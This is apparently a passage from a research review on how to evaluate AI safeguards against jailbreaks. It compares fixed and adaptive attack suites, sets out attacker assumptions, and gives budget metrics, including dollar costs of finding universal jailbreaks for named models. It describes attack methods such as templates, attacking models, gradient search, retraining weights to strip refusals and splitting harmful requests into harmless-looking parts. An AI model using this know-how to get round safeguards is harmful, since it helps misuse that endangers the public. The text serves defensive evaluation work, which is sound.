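Another problem arises when test items end up in a model's training data. Mazeika and colleagues reserve 410 of their requests for testing and forbid anyone to tune an attack or defence on them. Chao and colleagues hope developers will make models safer by training them on the stored jailbreaks. That may well help, but a model that refuses a jailbreak it saw in training might still accept a new one of the same kind, and nobody could tell from its score on the published set. Neither team measured how much this inflates scores. Outsiders usually can't measure it either, because companies rarely publish their training data. Keeping some test items secret would help, but other researchers couldn't check those items.

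Fixed sets of jailbreak attempts, however new or secret, miss what an attacker can learn from feedback. They record a near miss and a hopeless attempt as the same failure, but an adaptive attacker can build on the near miss. In the attack on Data Sentinel, the attacking model's early attempts were simple and failed at once, so a suite made of them would have given Data Sentinel a perfect score. Partway through its training, the model found a few attempts that partly worked and quickly improved them until they succeeded.

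Knowing how the defence works adds to this advantage. Against MELON on one model, the search attacker succeeded 76% of the time when it didn't know about the hidden check and 95% when it knew exactly how the check worked.

### What fixed suites are good for

Fixed suites take few resources to run. The MLCommons test described earlier sends each model 528 prompts, while Jain and colleagues needed about 26,000 model calls to test three models on 21 scenarios. Chao and colleagues designed their suite to run entirely on cloud services, so a small research group without its own graphics chips can use it.

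Fixed sets are also easier to repeat. The result of an adaptive test depends on the attacker as well as the defence. In the 945 contests, Claude Opus 4.6 won 16.8% of those in which it attacked and GPT-5.4 won 5.4%, against the same three defenders. A company that switched from one attacker to the other between two releases might think its safeguards had become three times better or worse when they hadn't changed. With a fixed set, a change in the score is much more likely to come from the model being tested.

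This makes fixed suites good at catching regressions, which are old faults that return after an update. A developer can rerun the same attacks on every new version and check whether any that used to fail now work. The attacks' age doesn't matter for this purpose. The harmless requests in JailbreakBench can similarly show that an update has made a model refuse too much.

A high attack success rate on a fixed suite is also informative. If a stored attack works, the weakness is real, and anyone who finds the attack online can use it. Evaluators can learn that a model fails against a published template without running an expensive adaptive test.

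But a low score shows only that the model resists the attacks on the list. Chao and colleagues tested defences by reusing attacks found on undefended models, and they describe the result as a lower bound on the worst-case success rate. The true rate can be much higher, as it turned out to be for MetaSecAlign, which scored 2%. These scores can't safely rank defences either, because the defence with the lower score may just happen to resist the attacks that were tried.

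Much of a fixed suite remains useful when an adaptive attacker replaces its stored attacks. Nasr and colleagues took their harmful requests for RPO and Circuit Breakers from HarmBench, and their agent tasks from AgentDojo. They measured the 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers on requests that had been public for more than a year.

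## What attacker should a safeguard evaluation assume?

When an evaluation uses an adaptive attacker instead of a stored list of attacks, the result depends on the attacker. In Jain and colleagues' contests, one model won three times as often as another when attacking the same defenders. A success rate therefore needs to come with an attacker model, a stated set of assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge, access, skill and resources.

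Measuring password strength also requires assuming an attacker. *A Canonical Password Strength Measure* (2015) gives the example of an attacker whose dictionary contains only one random-looking string. This attacker would crack that password on the first guess, however strong it looks. No real attacker would do this, but dismissing the example for that reason already assumes something about how real attackers behave. On this view, a password's strength is the defender's estimate of how much effort a plausible attack would take.

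### What the attacker wants and can do

Attackers were easy to describe when researchers studied image classifiers. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the attacker could change each pixel by at most a small fixed amount and succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label. This limit excluded many real attacks, but it let researchers compare defences on equal terms. With a language model, any text might be an attack, and success means obtaining "harmful" output, a term with no formal definition.

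One solution is to set an artificial limit for language models as well. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) compares attacks by how much computation they need and how likely their text is to occur in ordinary writing. This makes the comparison fairer, but real attackers don't care whether their text looks natural unless a filter blocks text that doesn't. Rando and colleagues think narrow problems like this are best for advancing the science, while work on real-world security can use looser definitions if the harm is clear. They want each paper to state whether it aims to advance the science or to improve real-world security.

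A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to describe the people it is worried about. In their example safety case, Clymer and colleagues are worried about novices working alone, and they choose the testers' conditions to match or exceed what a novice would have:

| Assumption to state | What Clymer and colleagues chose |
|---|---|
| Goal | Help with many requests, for a project lasting more than two weeks |
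| Knowledge | At least as much about the safeguards as a novice could find out |
| Access | Any input to an assistant that the developer hosts |
| Feedback | A score for each answer a tester submits |
| Skill | More skill at evading safeguards than novices have |
| Time | Long searches, which can last months |
| Money | Less than $30,000 for the novice, and equivalent resources for testers |
| Risk of a ban | Extra time added to a tester's record for each ban |

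Changing one row can change the conclusion. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument works poorly if a few answers are enough to cause serious harm, because it relies on safeguards repeatedly slowing the attacker over days or weeks. An attacker who needs only one answer also doesn't need a universal jailbreak.

A company may give access to the same model through a chat page and through a programming interface, which lets other software send requests directly, and may protect the two differently. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* therefore recommends that developers report how adequate the safeguards are separately for each major way they offer a model.

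Before choosing an attack, a tester also has to decide how many attempts the attacker can make, because the best attack depends on that number. *Measuring Password Strength* (2009) found this for guessing strategies.

Skill and motivation are harder to arrange than money. Clymer and colleagues suggest hiring contractors with a record of evading safeguards, paying them a bonus for success, and dropping those who do much worse than the rest. The testers shouldn't own shares in the developer, because they might profit from finding nothing.

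### Should the attacker know how the defence works?

The standard answer in computer security is Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. One reason is that a leaked key is easier to replace than a leaked design. Password storage follows this principle, since the hash functions are public and a thief who knows how a site uses them still has to guess the passwords. Blocki and Liu assume an ideal attacker who knows even more than the principle requires.

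An AI safeguard usually has no equivalent of a key, a small secret that the developer can change to restore the safeguard's strength. If attackers learn what a filter overlooks, the developer may have to retrain the filter. A test in which the attackers lack this knowledge can therefore produce a strength estimate that won't hold once attackers gain it.

In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained a small open-weight model to look for 11 signs of manipulation as a conversation develops, such as false claims of authority, before it decides whether to answer. Across seven existing attack methods, the average success rate fell from 74.9% to 14.5%. None of those methods was designed with this defence in mind, so the 14.5% applies to attackers who haven't studied the code or model, both of which Miah and colleagues have published. They acknowledge that someone who knew the 11 signs could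 try to avoid them.

Clymer and colleagues set a weaker requirement than Kerckhoffs's principle. Their testers must know at least as much as real novices will, so if the developer plans to describe its safeguards publicly after launch, the testers need that description in advance. This seems reasonable for a release decision, because secrecy can slow real attackers, but the resulting estimate holds only as long as the undisclosed details stay secret.

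Rando and colleagues agree that complicated, partly secret defences have clearly protected users. But they object that secrecy prevents outsiders from testing those defences properly, and that in other areas of security, keeping researchers out has led to serious breaches. A developer can reduce this conflict by giving testers details that it doesn't publish.

### The AI Security Institute's five principles

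The AI Security Institute published five principles for evaluating misuse safeguards in 2025, and they form a step-by-step plan:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve. A developer can turn a usage policy, such as a ban on using the model for cyberattacks, into a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. The Institute says it is valuable to name the threat actors and any assumptions here too.
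2. Describe the planned safeguards. System safeguards stop people who can use the model from getting harmful help. Access safeguards keep threat actors from using it at all. Maintenance safeguards keep the others effective over time. The plan doesn't cover protection against theft of the model.
3. Collect evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. This can come from red teams, fixed datasets or automated attacks, and can concern the whole system or one component. Third parties should either gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.
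4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that were strong enough at launch.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why. The Institute sees value in letting outsiders criticise this justification and in publishing it, with sensitive parts removed if necessary.

Clymer and colleagues follow these steps for their hypothetical developer. They require the assistant's expected harm to stay below a set threshold, and their threat actor is the novice in the table. Their maintenance safeguards include daily updates that block newly discovered jailbreaks and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. After launch, the red team keeps looking for new jailbreaks. If the estimated risk is heading above the threshold, the developer has a month to fix its safeguards or restrict access.

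The five steps make a developer's reasoning easier to check, but they don't prescribe a standard attacker. Two companies could follow all of them, assume very different attackers and publish results that can't be compared. GovAI wants shared benchmarks and standard reporting of how easily attackers can bypass safeguards, and it sketches "safeguard levels" for judging whether a deployment is adequate against particular threat actors. It notes that current evaluations mostly test the model's own safeguards and leave out parts such as access controls and monitoring after release; attackers in such tests don't risk losing an account.

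### Where the attacker resembles a password guesser

Miah and colleagues directly compare jailbreaking with password guessing, but only in one sentence of an appendix. They measure a defence by the attacker's average effort per successful jailbreak, calculated by dividing the average effort per harmful request by the success rate. They note that Bonneau similarly measures password strength as the expected number of attempts before success.

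Their measure also shares a weakness with the averages that Bonneau criticised. Suppose an attacker makes up to ten attempts on each of 100 requests, and 20 requests succeed on the first attempt while the others never do. The attacker makes 20 + 800 = 820 attempts, or 41 per success. If the same 20 requests succeed only on the tenth attempt, the attacker makes 1,000 attempts, or 50 per success. The two averages are similar, but an attacker who can try each request only once would get 20 answers in the first case and none in the second.

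The measure also depends heavily on the attack. Miah and colleagues' defence multiplied the cost per success by 3.1 for one attack and by 122 for another, compared with the undefended model. The larger figure is based on only two successes in 120 requests (1.7%), so one more success would have lowered it by about a third.

The rest of the comparison combines separate findings about passwords and AI safeguards. Attackers on either can fail many times with little consequence and need to succeed only once. The attacker that Timm and colleagues use to estimate dollar costs tries possible jailbreaks from a pool one at a time, much as a password guesser works through a wordlist.

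In both cases, defenders can limit the number of tries or make each one more expensive. *Bicycle Attacks Considered Harmful* (2020) considers a site that doesn't lock accounts but makes users solve puzzles meant to be difficult for software, so that an attacker may have to pay people to solve them. A rational attacker chooses the number of guesses that maximises the expected value of the cracked accounts minus the cost of guessing. In the earlier example, half of a site's users share one password and the rest choose at random among 262,144 others. If an account is worth 1,000 times as much as a guess costs, the first guess returns 500 times its cost on average. Each later guess has about a 1 in 262,144 chance of success and returns less than half a percent of its cost on average, so the attacker stops after one.

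Clymer and colleagues similarly treat bans as an added delay rather than an absolute limit. They use a separate group of testers to estimate how long a banned user would need to get a new account, and have experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods that the testers can't try. A password lockout protects the account under attack and can inconvenience its real owner, whereas a ban removes the attacker's own account.

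Both kinds of attacker can also choose easy targets. Weir and colleagues simulated an attacker who didn't care which accounts he got into, and Clymer and colleagues let testers attempt harmful requests in any order, starting with the easiest. This freedom favours the attacker, because a real misuse project needs particular answers at particular stages. A developer could make the test more realistic by assigning requests in the order a novice would need them.

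Attackers can choose among AI systems too. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, reports that robustness varies widely between providers and between subjects. Attackers blocked by one model's strong safeguards may therefore just switch to a competitor's less protected model, if it can give them the same help.

### When has an attack succeeded?

A password guess is either right or wrong, but a harmful answer can be vague, incomplete or partly mistaken. Rando and colleagues note that even people have trouble judging such answers unless they are experts, for example when deciding whether bomb instructions would work. Harmful output can also be useless to an attacker, as when a model repeats dangerous text the user has just typed in.

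Clymer and colleagues grade each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). They also have to decide how much testers should know about the right answer. Testers who don't know it could lose points for each wrong submission, as a novice would lose time by acting on bad advice. Clymer and colleagues instead let testers submit up to once every five minutes without penalty, which is less realistic and makes the task easier. Showing testers the correct answer in advance would make it easier still, but may be the best choice if they already know the answers from earlier rounds.

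Attackers can also combine partial answers. A nearly correct password guess gives a hash that doesn't match, and the attacker learns nothing about how close it was. But someone seeking harmful information can collect useful pieces from several conversations, and Clymer and colleagues allow their testers to do this. Rando and colleagues point out that a user can divide a harmful request into questions that look harmless. They are answering the argument that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than attacks on image classifiers, because a classifier has to recognise guacamole when it sees guacamole, whereas a model should never explain how to build explosives, whatever the context.

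Automated judges add their own errors. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six ways of judging jailbreaks and found that their agreement with human labels varied widely, even when the methods used the same language model. The best methods broke the judgment into parts. One split the harmful request into smaller criteria, and another checked for a refusal separately from how specific and convincing the answer was.

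A defence can also resemble the judge too closely. Rando and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the developer uses the judge as an output filter. The filter then blocks every answer that the judge would call harmful, so the defence gets a perfect score. An attacker can still get harmful answers that the judge misses, but the test records these as failed attacks.

Attacks also vary in overall severity. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed rating jailbreaks by how much capability they give the attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. The proposal resembles CVSS, a standard for scoring the severity of software flaws. Password researchers don't need such a rating to tell whether a guess worked, though some accounts are worth more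 than others.

### Sharing, patching and banning

A guessed password opens one person's account, or several if they reuse it, but a universal jailbreak can help anyone who obtains it. The closest equivalent in password cracking is a good wordlist or set of mangling rules. Attackers can share these too, but each attacker still has to use them to guess passwords.

Attackers need less skill when jailbreaks are shared. *Security Stress Test (2026)*, from FAR.AI, reports that a public jailbreak made for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every subject tested. Testing with unskilled people who have to invent their own attacks would underestimate the threat, because such people can use jailbreaks they could never have found themselves. Clymer and colleagues instead let testers search the internet for jailbreaks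 and buy them on black markets.

Clymer and colleagues also simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. With their illustrative figures, the risk takes three months to rise above the threshold, because a novice needs time to turn the model's help into harm. A developer that takes one month to respond would therefore act in time. However, they point out that a month would be too slow if someone could cause large-scale harm within days.

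The developer can often block a jailbreak without users having to do anything. Clymer and colleagues imagine updates every 24 hours, based on jailbreaks that filters detect or people report. This makes the safeguards hard to test fairly, because a tester with a universal jailbreak could use it on the whole list of harmful requests before the next update, whereas a real novice might be able to use only a few answers a day. The test therefore also runs an update whenever a tester gets three answers.

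Patching protects users but makes results harder to reproduce. Companies often change hosted models without announcing it, and Rando and colleagues warn that researchers may not know which version they tested or whether an attack still works. Unlike a password's guess number, which stays the same as long as the guessing method does, a jailbreak's success rate against a hosted model can drop suddenly, so researchers should report it with the test date and model version.

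### The missing equivalent of RockYou

The RockYou leak gave password researchers a large set of real passwords to study, but there has been no comparable leak of real jailbreak attempts. Companies can log what happens on their own systems, but a test designer also needs to know what people with harmful aims ask for and how long they persist before giving up.

The nearest substitutes come from organised testing. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and runs public red-teaming contests, lists 8.5 million red-teaming conversations in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. These show what motivated people can do, but contestants want to win, and may not make the same requests or give up at the same point as someone planning a crime. Gray Swan also keeps its benchmark items private, so outsiders can't use them the way researchers used the RockYou list.

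Clymer and colleagues instead rely on experts to choose representative requests and estimate how many people will attempt serious misuse, how much time they will spend and how likely they are to succeed. They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. In this respect, safeguard evaluators are closer to NIST in 2006, which had no good data on real passwords, than to Weir and colleagues in 2010.

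Even a large leak of jailbreak attempts might be less useful than the RockYou password leak was, because jailbreaks become outdated while people keep choosing passwords like "123456". Old attempts might still show what attackers want.

### When the attacker has the weights

Someone who downloads a model's weights is like a thief who steals a password file, except that they can change the safeguard itself. By training the model further, they may remove its refusals once and then get answers without a jailbreak for each request, whereas the thief still has to guess every password.

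Researchers who studied image classifiers weren't concerned with attackers who could retrain the model. Such an attacker could simply make the classifier inaccurate, which they didn't consider an interesting attack. Rando and colleagues explain that an attacker who retrains a language model can damage its other abilities and still succeed, as long as the model gives the harmful information.

Some researchers have tried to build models that resist such retraining. Rando and colleagues report that other researchers broke many of these defences by changing both the model and its inputs. These defences are also hard to test, because an attacker can change far more numbers in the model than in an input, often about 1,000 times as many, and has many more training settings to choose from. A failed attack may only mean that the tester chose the wrong settings. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*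 sees much less progress in defending against attackers who can change the weights than in protecting hosted models.

A developer could try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing harmful material from its training data, though Clymer and colleagues warn that much of this material also has legitimate uses. They add that current methods for erasing knowledge after training are fragile.

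An attacker model for downloadable weights should therefore include the resources needed to retrain the model as well as those needed to find a jailbreak. The MLCommons test sends single messages to open-weight models, which is a reasonable way to compare how they respond to ordinary users, but it doesn't measure how well they would resist someone who retrains them first.

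## How is attack success reported against the attacker's budget?

Stating an attacker's resources is useful only if the results also show what those resources achieve. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two imaginary models asked to write a defamatory article about a public figure. The first complies on the first attempt and the second on the tenth. A test that allows ten attempts gives both models an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%, although the second took ten times as much effort to break.

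*State of Jailbreaks* reports that the AI Security Institute's time to break a system ranged from ten minutes to seven hours.

Older branches of computer security describe a system's strength by its work factor, the amount of computation an attacker needs to break it. Ehghaghi and colleagues take a similar view of language models. They think developers should try to make attacks require more resources than realistic attackers have, since this can protect people as effectively as lowering the success rate. Several papers from 2026 report attack success together with effort, but they measure effort in different units.

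### Reading a budget curve

A budget curve plots the attack success rate against the attacker's budget. In He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, the budget is *B*, the number of times the attacker may call the target, which is the model under attack. For *n* harmful requests, the success rate is

ASR@*B* = (1/*n*) Σ *s<sub>i</sub>*(*B*)

where *s<sub>i</sub>*(*B*) is 1 if the judge counts any of the first *B* responses to request *i* as harmful, and 0 otherwise.

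Suppose an attacker tries ten requests with up to 20 calls each. Three succeed on the first call, two on the fourth and one on the twentieth, and the other four never succeed. The curve starts at 30%, rises to 50% at four calls and reaches 60% at 20.

A company that cuts users off after five calls would use this curve to look up the success rate at that budget, which is 50%. Someone who wants to know how many calls it takes to break half the requests would look up the smallest budget that reaches 50%, which is four calls. These readings match Bonneau's first two measures for passwords, the share of accounts cracked with a fixed number of guesses and the number of guesses needed to crack a fixed share.

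He and colleagues also report the average number of calls used per request, counting failed requests at the full budget. In the example, this is (3 × 1 + 2 × 4 + 1 × 20 + 4 × 20) / 10 = 11.1 calls. This average has the same form as Bonneau's third measure, which allows for attackers who stop working on an account once they have opened it. The paper doesn't mention this match, which comes from comparing the two sets of definitions. But Bonneau's attacker knows the best guessing order, whereas a budget curve describes one particular attack, so a model has a different curve for every attack on it.

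### Counting calls to the target

He and colleagues gave 11 published attacks the same limit of 100 calls per request. They chose calls as the unit because every attack on a hosted model must make them, anyone can count them, and companies restrict them with rate limits and bans. The targets were two sizes of Llama 3.1, two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, and GPT-4o, all well behind today's best models.

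The choice of budget changed which attack looked stronger. Against the smaller Llama model, an attack in which a language model develops its most promising attempts succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls, while an attack that makes random changes to the prompt succeeded on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, the random attack was ahead by 96.0% to 91.5%. A researcher could make either attack look far better by giving it 100 calls and the other five. He and colleagues found that papers often compare success rates from unequal budgets.

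Simple attacks did well under equal conditions. These are the averages over all five models for some of the attacks:

| Attack | Success within 100 calls | Average calls per request |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that disguises requests before sending them | 98.7% | 3.9 |
| Eight hand-written templates | 90.7% | At most 8 |
| Random changes to the prompt | 81.3% | 42.5 |
| Language model that develops its most promising attempts | 70.3% | 40.3 |
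| Language model that repeatedly revises an attempt | 60.8% | 47.8 |

The templates' curve is flat after eight calls because the attacker has no more templates to try. The curve for Hashcat's smallest set of rules flattens for the same reason. Neither flat part measures how much the target could withstand.

The crossing curves matter most for ranking attacks. Judging a model requires the highest curve at each budget, because an attacker can choose whichever attack works best at that budget. The attack in the first row succeeded on 99% of requests to the smaller Llama model, with an average of 2.5 calls, so the order of the two slower attacks has little bearing on how safe that model is.

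Counting only calls to the target can also understate the work an attack requires. The attack in the first row needs few such calls partly because it uses an attacking model to rewrite a request, often several times, before sending it to the target. Other attacks make more calls to the target and far fewer to the attacking model. He and colleagues reported the two counts separately and found that no existing attack that uses an attacking model was best on both.

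They then combined some of the low-budget techniques into a new attack. It succeeded on 85% of requests to GPT-5 within 20 calls and made about seven calls to the attacking model per request. They used a different judge for this test, so the 85% isn't directly comparable with the figures in the table.

A budget curve can also rise because of the judge's mistakes. Each additional response gives the judge another chance to mark a harmless answer as harmful, and one such error is enough to count a failed request as a success. Timm and colleagues' judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attempts. At that rate, if errors were independent, a request that never really succeeded would have a 21% chance of counting as a success after ten calls and a 90% chance after 100. Real errors are probably less independent, since a judge may keep making the same decision about similar responses. To partly guard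 against this problem, He and colleagues also grade how specific and convincing the first successful response is.

### Counting computation

Calls also vary in how much work they involve. One step of a gradient-based attack runs the target about 130 times to find a promising change, while an attack with a stored template runs it once. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore count floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. They estimate the cost of running a model as

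*C* ≈ 2*NL*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *L* is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. A model with 8 billion parameters that handles 250 tokens uses about 2 × 8 billion × 250 = 4 trillion operations. They add up this cost for the target, any attacking model and the judge. The total doesn't depend on which chips the attacker owns, and one can convert it into energy, time or money for a given machine.

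They ran three attacks on ten models with up to ten steps per request and repeated each test with ten random seeds. To summarise a curve, they report the average computation per request that an attack had used when its success rate first reached 50%. This is closer to Bonneau's third measure than to his second, because it is the average the attacker used rather than the most the attacker had to be ready to use.

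Here are the results for two of the attacks on five models, in trillions of operations:

| Model | Template attack: success | Computation to reach 50% | Gradient attack: success | Computation to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 99% | 8.2 | 99% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 98% | 13.4 | 81% | 173.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 94% | 22.8 | 73% | 399.7 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 86% | 21.2 | 36% | Not reached |
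| Qwen3, 4 billion, extra safety training | 83% | 24.5 | 67% | 189.0 |

The template attack succeeded almost equally often against the two smallest models, but it took over 60% more computation against the larger one. The gradient attack needed 20 times as much computation against the largest Qwen2.5 model as against the smallest.

However, the largest model has 14 times as many parameters, so running it takes about 14 times as much computation. Most of the twentyfold increase therefore comes from the model's size rather than better resistance. If a company hosts the model, its machines do that part of the computation, and the attacker pays only what the company charges.

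Extra safety training made the Qwen3 model more robust against one attack but less so against another. The success rate of an attacking model that revises its attempts fell from 98% to 75%, and the compute it needed to reach 50% success rose from 31.3 trillion to 44.8 trillion operations. But the gradient attack's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues also found that the compute needed to break a single model can differ about fivefold between categories of harm, so a total over all categories can obscure one that takes little compute to break.

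By the paper's own formula, one template attempt on a model with 8 billion parameters should take more than 30 trillion operations, because the judge is equally large and reads about 2,000 tokens. Yet the paper reports only 9.2 trillion for a 50% success rate against one such model. The comparisons between models may still hold, but the totals are not a reliable measure of the compute an attacker would actually need.

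### Cost per success

Miah and colleagues use a simpler measure for their defence, TRACE. They divide the average effort per harmful request by the success rate. Suppose an attacker averages 40 queries on each of 100 requests and succeeds on 20 of them. The attacker makes 4,000 queries for 20 successes, or 200 per success, which equals 40 divided by 0.2. If the attacker averages ten queries against the undefended model and succeeds on 80% of requests, each success takes an average of 12.5 queries, so the defence increases the queries per success by a factor of 16.

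Miah and colleagues divide the effort an attack takes against a defended model by the effort the same attack takes against an undefended one. They report this ratio because they measure effort in different units across their seven attacks: turns of conversation for two, separate attempts for two, rounds of a search for two and reformulations of the request for one. The division cancels the unit, but the effort itself still can't be compared across attacks, so the ratio doesn't show which attack takes the least effort against a defended model.

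The ratio also depends on when the tester gives up. Suppose the limit in the example was 48 queries per request and the 20 successes took eight queries on average, which gives the average of 40 queries per request. If the tester doubles the limit to 96 and no further request succeeds, that average rises to 78.4 and the number of queries per success rises to 392. The unchanged defence then looks almost twice as strong.

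With a low limit on attempts, however, the ratio mostly reflects the difference in success rates. Miah and colleagues' largest result, a 122-fold increase in cost, comes from an attack that makes at most six attempts per request. The success rate was 52 times as high without the defense as with it, so additional effort accounts for a factor of only about 2.3.

One of their other tests shows what a single ratio leaves out. They let an attack that sends single messages make up to ten attempts per request:

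| Attempts allowed | Llama 3.1 undefended | Llama 3.1 with TRACE | Qwen3 undefended | Qwen3 with TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 11.7% | 68.3% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 21.7% | 80.8% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 90.8% | 38.3% | 95.8% | 16.7% |

On the Llama model, the defence prevented 83% of the successes an attacker would otherwise have had within three attempts, but only 58% of those within ten. The average number of attempts rose from 3.5 to 8.0, so the formula gives about 3.9 attempts per success without the defence and 21 with it, or about 5.4 times as many. That ratio alone wouldn't show that the defence helps less against a more persistent attacker.

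### Discounting slow successes

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, keep a percentage but give less credit for slow successes. A failed request scores 0, and a successful one scores

1 − 0.2 × (*K*/*N*)<sup>2</sup>

where *K* is the number of calls after the first and *N* is the most the test allows. A success on the first call scores 1, one that uses half the extra calls scores 0.95, and one that uses them all scores 0.8. The adjusted success rate is the average score. Menon and Cheng chose this discount because each call gives the company another chance to notice the attack, though they did not test any way of detecting one.

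Against the open-weight model Zephyr, a persuasion attack that sends one message succeeded on 60.8% of requests, and an attacking model given 20 rounds succeeded on 60.0%. The adjusted rates, 60.8% and 48.0%, show that the first attack is quicker.

The discount was also less informative for the attack with 20 rounds. The adjusted rate was exactly four fifths of the ordinary rate on all three models tested: 17% became 13.6%, 31% became 24.8%, and 60% became 48%. This is the largest possible discount, which means every success counted as if it had used the full budget. Menon and Cheng confirm that this attack ran for all 20 rounds, so the adjusted rates don't show how early it could have succeeded.

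The discount also depends on *N*, so scores for attacks with different limits aren't comparable. A success that takes 20 extra calls scores 0.8 if the limit is 20 but 0.999 if the limit is 250, which was the gradient attack's limit in this study. The factor of 0.2 is a choice too. With it, even the slowest success scores 0.8, four times as much as a company might want if it expects to ban most attackers by then.

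Menon and Cheng advise researchers to publish the ordinary success rate beside the adjusted one, because an adjusted rate of 48% could describe an attack that succeeds immediately on 48% of requests or one that succeeds slowly on 60%. Even together, the two rates give only a rough idea of the curve.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

In the AI Security Leaderboard, Timm and colleagues estimate the dollar cost of finding one universal jailbreak, whereas the other measures count the effort spent on each harmful request.

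Their estimate assumes an attacker who has FAR.AI's own software. It combines 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, into complete jailbreaks. The attacker takes these candidates in random order and does the following:

1. Test each candidate on eight harmful requests, and discard it if it succeeds on fewer than half.
2. Test each survivor on a total of 103 requests, and stop at the first one that succeeds on at least 75%.

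The number 103 comes from a statistical calculation. It is large enough to distinguish, with reasonable confidence, a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works only 75% of the time. The expected cost is then

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for similar jailbreaks

As an invented example, suppose an attempt costs two cents, a tenth of the candidates pass the first test, and one in 100 is universal. Every candidate takes 8 attempts, and those that pass take another 95, so the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts, or 35 cents. The attacker expects to try 100 candidates, for a total of $35. If most of the working jailbreaks are variations on one idea, correcting for that might double the cost to $70.

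Timm and colleagues make this correction because a model with ten separate weaknesses is more exposed than one with ten versions of the same weakness. But an attacker who picks candidates at random would find a working one equally soon in both cases. The corrected figure therefore describes the model's exposure better, but it is a less accurate estimate of how many candidates this attacker would have to try.

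The team tested four leading models in July 2026. It graded safeguards as weak if the cost was below $500, moderate from $500 to $5,000, and strong above that. The table also includes a less careful attacker who skips the first test and tries every candidate on all 103 requests.

| Area | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5, no first test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no first test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
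| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyberattack | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in any area, so those models' figures are all "over $14,200". That number is a statistical lower limit on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak with this method, if one exists. It can't show which model is stronger, or whether either resists biological misuse better than Grok does.

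The grades depend on whether the attacker first tests candidates cheaply. If the attacker skips this test, Gemini's grade for protection against cyberattack rises from moderate to strong, and all four of Grok's weak grades rise to moderate. The lower prices, which assume the test, are the more cautious estimates because a real attacker has no reason to skip it.

FAR.AI also publishes a simpler figure, the total spent on testing divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Its launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $58 for Grok overall and $24 for cyberattack, which FAR.AI calls Grok's weakest area. By the other calculation, cyberattack is the most expensive of the four areas in which Grok failed. Timm and colleagues say the choice of method doesn't change how the models rank. Their results support this, but the choice does change which area a developer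 would fix first.

Varying the assumptions one at a time never changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the prices a lot. The cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of requests in the second test, so an attacker pays partly for certainty that a real attacker may not want. The price also falls when a universal jailbreak must work on a larger share of requests, because the higher threshold takes fewer requests to confirm, even though an attacker would hardly expect to pay less for a more reliable jailbreak.

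Skill makes an even larger difference. Of the 1,000 random candidates, 63 were universal against Grok in at least one area. When an experienced red-teamer chose the combinations, 385 of 500 were. That success rate is about 12 times as high, so the attack would have cost the red-teamer much less. Adaptive attacks might lower the cost further. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says on The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that a test without them is deliberately not the hardest possible.

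Timm and colleagues don't derive the $500 and $5,000 limits from what attackers can afford, and the limits look low compared with the budget in the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues. The novice in that case has up to $30,000, several times the price of a jailbreak for a model at the bottom of the "strong" range. That budget is also more than twice the $14,200 lower limit, so even the best results here don't show that such a novice would fail.

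The proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards doesn't use these prices. To meet it, developers must deploy safeguards good enough that no known or easily found jailbreak of the listed types can reliably get harmful help with weapons of mass casualty or cyberattacks. A model that fails lacks protections that other companies already use, but one that passes may still be insecure because the standard leaves out many attacks. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. This seems a reasonable use for a test with static attacks, because governments would act on failure, which is the informative result.

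### What each unit leaves out

The best unit depends on which resource is scarce for the attacker. These units also differ in whether an outsider can check the result:

| Unit | What it leaves out | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the target | Preparation, computation on the attacker's own machines, skill | Yes, for any model they can use |
| Computation | The chance of detection, human work, what a company charges | Only for models whose size they know |
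| Effort per success | When the successes came, comparison with other attacks | Yes, if the attack and its limits are public |
| Dollars for a universal jailbreak | Skill, bans, the cost of developing the software | The price per attempt, but not the full search without the software |

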